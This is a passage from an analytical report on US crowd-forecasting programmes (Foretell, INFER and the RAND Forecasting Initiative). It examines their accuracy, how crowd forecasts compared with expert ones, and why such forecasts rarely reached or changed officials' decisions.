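The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive of 298 scored questions could show how accurate the forecasts were, but its front page gives no overall accuracy figure. The four questions in the table show how much the results vary. They are the two on trade, the one on ASML, and a 2020 question on how much of the revenue of the five largest producers of chip-making equipment would come from China. The last column shows what a person with no information would have forecast.

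| Question | Forecasters | Crowd's final chance for the range that came true | Equal chance for each range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US-China trade in 2021 | 69 | 9% | 20% |
| US-China trade in 2022 | 62 | 30% | 20% |
| China's share of equipment producers' revenue in 2021 | 63 | 44% | 20% |
| ASML's profit in the first quarter of 2026 | 27 | 76% | 25% |

The crowd favoured the correct range in the last two cases. The ASML question was easier than the others because it stayed open until the day after the quarter ended. Four questions are far too few to judge the programme by, and its best-known successes are not enough either. Lennart Heim, a Pro Forecaster who also worked at RAND, recalled in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* that he was in a group that correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but with 409 questions on the site, some forecasters were bound to get a famous one right.

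There is stronger evidence that some people were better forecasters than others. Samotsvety's three members finished fifth, sixth and seventh in the 2020 season, and the team reports that its forecasters came first, second, fourth and fifth in 2021. Luck alone would not usually produce such high rankings two seasons in a row. Rankings based on a few questions are less reliable. On RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard in autumn 2024, the leader had forecast on 21 questions, but 11 of the top 17 had forecast on only one.

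The Pro Forecasters also beat the crowd, though the size of their lead is unclear. INFER reported in *Looking back* (2023) that its 85 Pros had improved their relative Brier score by 0.447 over the year, and took this as a sign of growing accuracy. But the site added up relative scores, so a team that stayed slightly ahead of the crowd would improve its total all year without forecasting any better. Spread over the 115 questions INFER had that year, 0.447 is about 0.004 per question, roughly the benefit of saying 19 percent instead of 20 about something that does not happen. The true figure was probably higher, as some questions would not have closed by the end of the year.

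The RAND Forecasting Initiative published a chart for 2024 in which the 50 Pros' total score kept improving as questions closed, and concluded that the Pros had consistently outperformed the crowd. The programme had picked most of the Pros for their past scores, so a continuing lead suggests real skill, or at least that paying people to update their forecasts makes them more accurate.

It is less certain that they beat the crowd forecast itself. Accounts of the scoring rule differ, and "the crowd" may have meant a typical participant. One forecaster's RAND Forecasting Initiative profile is weak evidence for this. The forecaster's total score for the 2024 season was +0.024, just worse than the benchmark, and ranked 86th out of 167. If the benchmark had been the crowd forecast, someone who nearly matched it would normally have ranked higher, since an average of many forecasts tends to beat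 most of the people in it. The evidence is weak because people who answer few questions also end up near zero.

According to Samotsvety, its total score in 2021 was −3.259 (lower is better), compared with −0.889 for the second-placed team and −0.267 for the paid Pros. Although these totals depend partly on how many questions each team answered, the Pros were not the most successful group on the site.

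### Experts and other forecasters

A policy office deciding whether to use a crowd would most want to know whether experts forecast more accurately. Page and colleagues promised in 2020 to study the crowd's accuracy relative to subject-matter experts during the rest of the pilot, but CSET does not appear to have published that comparison. The closest project in CSET's list of its forecasting work used crowd forecasts to help settle disagreements among experts about the Defense Department and Silicon Valley.

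In 2023, INFER compared its crowd's forecasts with those of two outside groups. It posted the same questions on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet as Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's forecasting programme. It also put questions about AI and misinformation to people attending the Phoenix Challenge, a seminar funded by the Defense Department, and found striking differences between their forecasts and its crowd's. INFER did not report which group was more accurate in either case.

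RAND eventually ran a comparison with experts. In 2024 its researchers wanted to know how soon China could make its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and are a target of US export controls. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its crowd two questions and took forecasts until the end of November:

- Would a Chinese organisation produce a deep-ultraviolet immersion machine able to process at least 140 wafers an hour before 1 January 2026?
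- Would one produce or sell a more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machine able to process at least 90 wafers an hour before 1 January 2030?

RAND also asked a workshop of experts about the subject using the Delphi method, in which participants typically give estimates, learn what the others think and then revise their estimates. It published the results in May 2026 as *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*. The experts were slightly more accurate than the crowd, and the two groups identified similar factors, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), which catalogues think-tank reports.

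This comparison is the closest the programme came to the test CSET had promised, but it is weak evidence about which method is better in general. The second question's deadline is still years away, so if accuracy was judged on these two questions, the result rests on a single event, and whichever group happened to forecast it better would win. An office choosing between a workshop and a crowd would need dozens of such comparisons. The similarity between the groups' lists of factors may be the more useful finding, since it suggests that a public crowd can work out what matters even in a very technical field.

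AI systems have since caught up with strong human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance, after leading by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a similar result on a benchmark that takes some of its questions from RAND's site. The main reason to pay for a human crowd would now be what it provides besides probabilities, such as specialist knowledge and original reasoning.

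## How forecasts reached officials and what use they made of them

CSET's most direct attempt to bring crowd forecasts into a policy debate concerned the Defense Department's relationship with Silicon Valley. The department had been courting technology companies since 2015, but in 2018 Google employees protested against their company's work for it. Experts disagreed about how serious the rift was and whether it would heal. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) describes how CSET tried to identify the specific forecasts behind this disagreement, which the Foretell crowd could then judge as a reliable third party.

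CSET interviewed and surveyed 17 stakeholders, including staff of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, former defence officials, and two people from CSET itself. The interviews suggested six drivers of the Defense Department's relationship with technology companies: Chinese military aggression, Chinese technical capability, the strength of the American technology sector, political polarisation, distrust of the military and government, and protests in Silicon Valley. CSET also chose two measures of the relationship itself, the department's contracts with these companies and its access to technical talent. It then picked 19 signposts to represent the drivers and measures.

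The stakeholders forecast the signposts, judged how a change in each driver would affect relations, and said how they expected relations to change over five years. Ten expected relations to improve, five expected no change and two expected them to get worse. On Foretell, 382 people had made more than 2,700 forecasts on the same signposts by early November 2021.

### Could the crowd settle the argument?

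As the Iran example showed, a crowd forecast can help when experts disagree about which events will happen, but not when they disagree about the effects of those events.

The stakeholders mostly agreed about what would help or harm relations between the department and Silicon Valley. For example, 82 percent thought more Chinese military aggression would bring the two closer, and 76 percent thought more protests would harm relations. The exception was a stronger technology sector, which four thought would help and five thought would do harm. All four who thought it would help were among the ten optimists, but with so few people this pattern falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

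The ten optimists and the other seven disagreed more about what would happen. They differed significantly on three signposts, and the crowd was closer to the seven on all three.

| Forecast for 2024 | Ten optimists | Other seven | Crowd |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Americans with low confidence in the military | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
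| Annual value of the same companies' defence contracts | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

These results support the pessimists less than they appear to. With 19 signposts and the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference. If the signposts were independent, chance would produce three or more about 7 percent of the time. They were not independent, since two of the three significant differences concern the same five companies. Page also reports that the crowd was closer to the less optimistic group more often than to the optimists. This is true of the eight signposts on which forecasts correlated most strongly with overall expectations, where the crowd was closer to the less optimistic group on five. But CSET published both groups' averages for 13 signposts, and the crowd was closer to the optimists on eight of them.

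The three differences are also hard to interpret. CSET used contracts as one measure of the relationship, so anyone who expected better relations would expect more contracts. That difference is part of the disagreement rather than an explanation for it. Revenue was a signpost for the strength of the technology sector, but the stakeholders disagreed about whether a stronger sector would help. Someone who thinks rich companies have little need for defence money should see a low revenue forecast as good news for the department.

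The groups differed by three percentage points on confidence in the military, the only factor that could explain their disagreement. That difference may not be the cause, because a generally hopeful person may expect both a trusted military and good relations with Silicon Valley.

The crowd also had the advantage of being able to update its forecasts, while the stakeholders answered only once. After the survey, new figures showed that funding for private technology companies had risen 25 percent from the previous quarter, well above what any stakeholder had expected. The crowd forecast higher funding than either group of stakeholders did, but probably because of this news rather than better judgment.

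Voronoi, a data-graphics site, puts the 2024 revenue of the five companies plus Nvidia and Tesla at $2.04 trillion. The five alone therefore earned less than every forecast in the table, and the crowd's forecast was at least $260 billion too high. But in early 2021, the five companies' revenue was exceeding the crowd's predictions, according to the background note to a similar question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive.

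Gallup's 2024 poll found that 61 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, which leaves just under 40 percent with less. Both groups and the crowd had expected about 30 percent. (The contracts forecast is harder to check because CSET took its figures from Bloomberg Government, a subscription service.)

The crowd's forecasts were therefore closer to the outcomes on both questions, but its errors were about as large as the gap between the two groups, or larger. A stakeholder who moved towards the crowd's forecast would have been slightly less wrong but would still have missed the fall in confidence.

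Page wanted stakeholders to reconsider any forecast that was far from the others, then consider what the change implied for their view of the whole relationship. He reports no second survey, so the study cannot show whether anyone did. Foretell's *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues* lists the technology workforce and semiconductor trade as possible next subjects, but CSET handed the site to Maryland in January 2022.

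### INFER's route into government

INFER wanted officials to choose the questions and, eventually, to forecast on sites of their own. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced in autumn 2021 that the National Intelligence Council would launch a forecasting platform in 2022. The council coordinates analysis across the intelligence agencies. Ciocca and her co-authors expected INFER to open two more sites later in 2022 for staff of civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

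That December, INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022) promised an internal site for the whole government in 2023. INFER's review of 2023 did not mention it. In September 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) still described classified government sites as a goal. No public record shows that any of these sites opened.

Officials requested forecasts through the public site. INFER listed parts of the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies as partners, and chose its topics for 2022 with them. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, an unnamed government stakeholder wanted forecasts in 2024 on Syria, the South China Sea and economic crises in Africa and South America. The evidence for these requests comes from the programme itself, which seldom named the office that made them.

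The evidence that INFER delivered reports is firmer, though it doesn't show how many officials read them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists 27 reports on strategic issues between March 2022 and May 2024. The early ones were mostly about microelectronics, AI and synthetic biology. From October 2023 most were monthly reports on Iran, which account for 15 of the 27, and two in spring 2024 covered the war in Ukraine. INFER also sent regional reports on elections and diplomacy, and five alerts about large changes in a crowd forecast, such as one on protests in Russia in May 2022. The issue reports summarised the forecasts, how they had changed and why. INFER found that stakeholders valued the reasons at least as much as the probabilities.

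Under RAND, the most visible users were RAND's own researchers, so a forecast could reach officials as part of a longer study. One team wanted to know how Russian propaganda might affect Germany's 2025 elections, and others were working on African security and on China's ability to make lithography machines. In its RAND Forecasting Initiative review of 2024, RAND described most of these uses as plans. The Africa team, for example, intended to use the forecasts in future commentaries. In 2026 the lithography team published a comparison of crowd and expert forecasts, which is the clearest public example of a policy study using the programme's forecasts, though it was written by RAND rather than a government office.

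No public case shows that a forecast from Foretell, INFER or RAND changed an official's decision. There could be a secret one, since intelligence agencies were among the users and most of their reports are classified. But the programme had good reason to publicise any success, and Russell had promised forecasters events about how their work was informing policy. INFER's review of its work in 2023 includes changes as minor as the addition of emojis to comments, but mentions no decision that a forecast changed. If forecasts did change decisions, it was probably rare, or the officials did not tell the programme.

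### Why earlier programmes failed

The intelligence agencies ran their own prediction market on a classified network from 2010 to 2020 and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 national security professionals about the market and about ACE, the tournament that inspired Foretell. The market's forecasts had proved more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, but one interviewee estimated that analysts had cited them in only 10 to 20 finished reports while it ran. None of the 25 knew of any attempt to use ACE's forecasts in a finished report.

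The market also had no permanent host agency. The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for it and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished product was not a research agency's job. The market's funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues sorted the interviewees' explanations into five groups:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---:|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
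| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about how well the forecasts worked | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Bureaucratic politics included analysts' fear that a record of their forecasts would expose their mistakes, and discomfort with a system that gave junior and senior analysts' views the same weight. One analyst who ignored the market said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all."

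These percentages are rough. They come mainly from answers to a question about how to make future programmes last, and an answer counted towards an obstacle if any of the three researchers thought it relevant. Most interviewees already had some connection with forecasting, so people who had never heard of it may have had other reasons for not using it.

Ciocca and colleagues, who worked at the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, probably used largely the same interviews. Both papers report 25 interviews and a nearly identical question, and Horowitz worked on both, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. Ciocca and her co-authors blame earlier failures on programmes designed for no particular user, benefits that officials could not see, and the gap between paying for research and paying for a working service.

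### What officials wanted

Many of the officials interviewed preferred an explicit percentage to a verbal estimate. On the intelligence agencies' official scale, "likely" can mean anything from 55 to 80 percent, and interviewees gave values mostly between 50 and 75 percent for "moderately likely". One suggested rounding percentages to the nearest five so as not to exaggerate their precision. Officials also wanted to know who the forecasters were and the reasoning behind their forecasts. They said that analysts who disagreed with the crowd should explain why, and that forecasts should appear in the briefings officials already read, such as the President's Daily Brief.

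INFER supplied probabilities, the reasoning behind them and regular updates. But deciding what goes into the president's briefing, or making analysts respond to crowd forecasts, takes someone with authority inside government. Interviewees told Samotin and colleagues that a senior "champion" could overcome most of the other obstacles. Sixty percent of interviewees also favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. Opponents expected such a requirement to lead to box-ticking and resentment.

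Perry World House's interviewees saw, on average, a 74 percent chance that the government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. Just over half gave a figure below 70 percent, so if those people averaged 60, the rest must have averaged about 90. Nobody can score the forecast properly, because the interviewers asked whether efforts to implement forecasting would "succeed" without defining success. The forecast period runs into the early 2030s, but INFER, which Ciocca and colleagues gave as one reason for the optimism, has already closed.

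Their other reason was Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform that the British government opened in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes its forecasters as civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies. INFER (2023) reported that by February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries. Cosmic Bazaar belongs to the office responsible for standards in British intelligence analysis, whereas the American market had no official home. Many of its forecasters also work alongside the people who might use the results.

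This may well make adoption easier. But the success that Ciocca and her co-authors describe is mostly in getting people to participate. They give no example of a British decision that a forecast changed, so the public evidence that forecasts changed decisions is no better for Britain than for INFER.

### Would better questions be enough?

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, blames the weak uptake partly on the questions. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for the administration that took office in 2025, the group argues that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and score over ones that mattered to policy. It proposes that officials from bodies such as the National Security Council help write the questions, and that forecasts go into regular briefings. It suggests RAND's programme as one that could run a pilot.

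A simple model shows why involving officials could help. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ if some event happens. Taking it is worthwhile when the probability $p$ satisfies

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

If moving staff out of a city costs $3 million and would avoid a $10 million loss in the event of fighting, the move is worthwhile only when the chance of fighting is above 30 percent. A crowd forecast that raises an official's estimate from 20 to 40 percent should therefore change the decision, but an equally large rise from 40 to 60 percent should not. Forecasters cannot know this threshold unless the official tells them.

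One interviewee in Samotin and colleagues' study thought that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. Dan Spokojny of fp21, a group that works on improving how governments make foreign policy, argues in *Forecasting in Policymaking* (2022) that officials with settled views are unlikely to change them just because a probability has become more precise. He adds that they may notice only the forecasts that suit them. *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (Stratman, Patel and Scannell, 2023) favours crowd forecasting but warns that decision-makers may not welcome it even if its value is proven.

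Samotin and colleagues cite some evidence to the contrary, from experiments in which small differences in probability influenced national security professionals' decisions. But participants in an experiment are shown the probabilities and asked to decide, while a busy official may never open the report that contains them.

INFER's experience suggests that better questions are not enough to change decisions. INFER chose topics with officials and held workshops to turn their concerns into questions, which is much of what the Federation proposed for question writing, but there is no public case of its forecasts changing a decision. Spokojny thought forecasts would have more influence if they compared the likely results of the options under discussion. Officials would then have to say what each policy was meant to achieve, and could not easily treat the forecast as background reading. Page had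 recommended such comparisons as the next step for CSET's method. However, officials may resent forecasters intruding on political choices, and researchers have tested such forecasts less thoroughly than ordinary ones.

The Federation of American Scientists also proposed that the government review how forecasts had influenced decisions and what happened afterwards. An official could record an intended decision before seeing the crowd forecast and note any change after reading it. Even if the review were classified, the government would learn from it whether its effort was producing any benefit.
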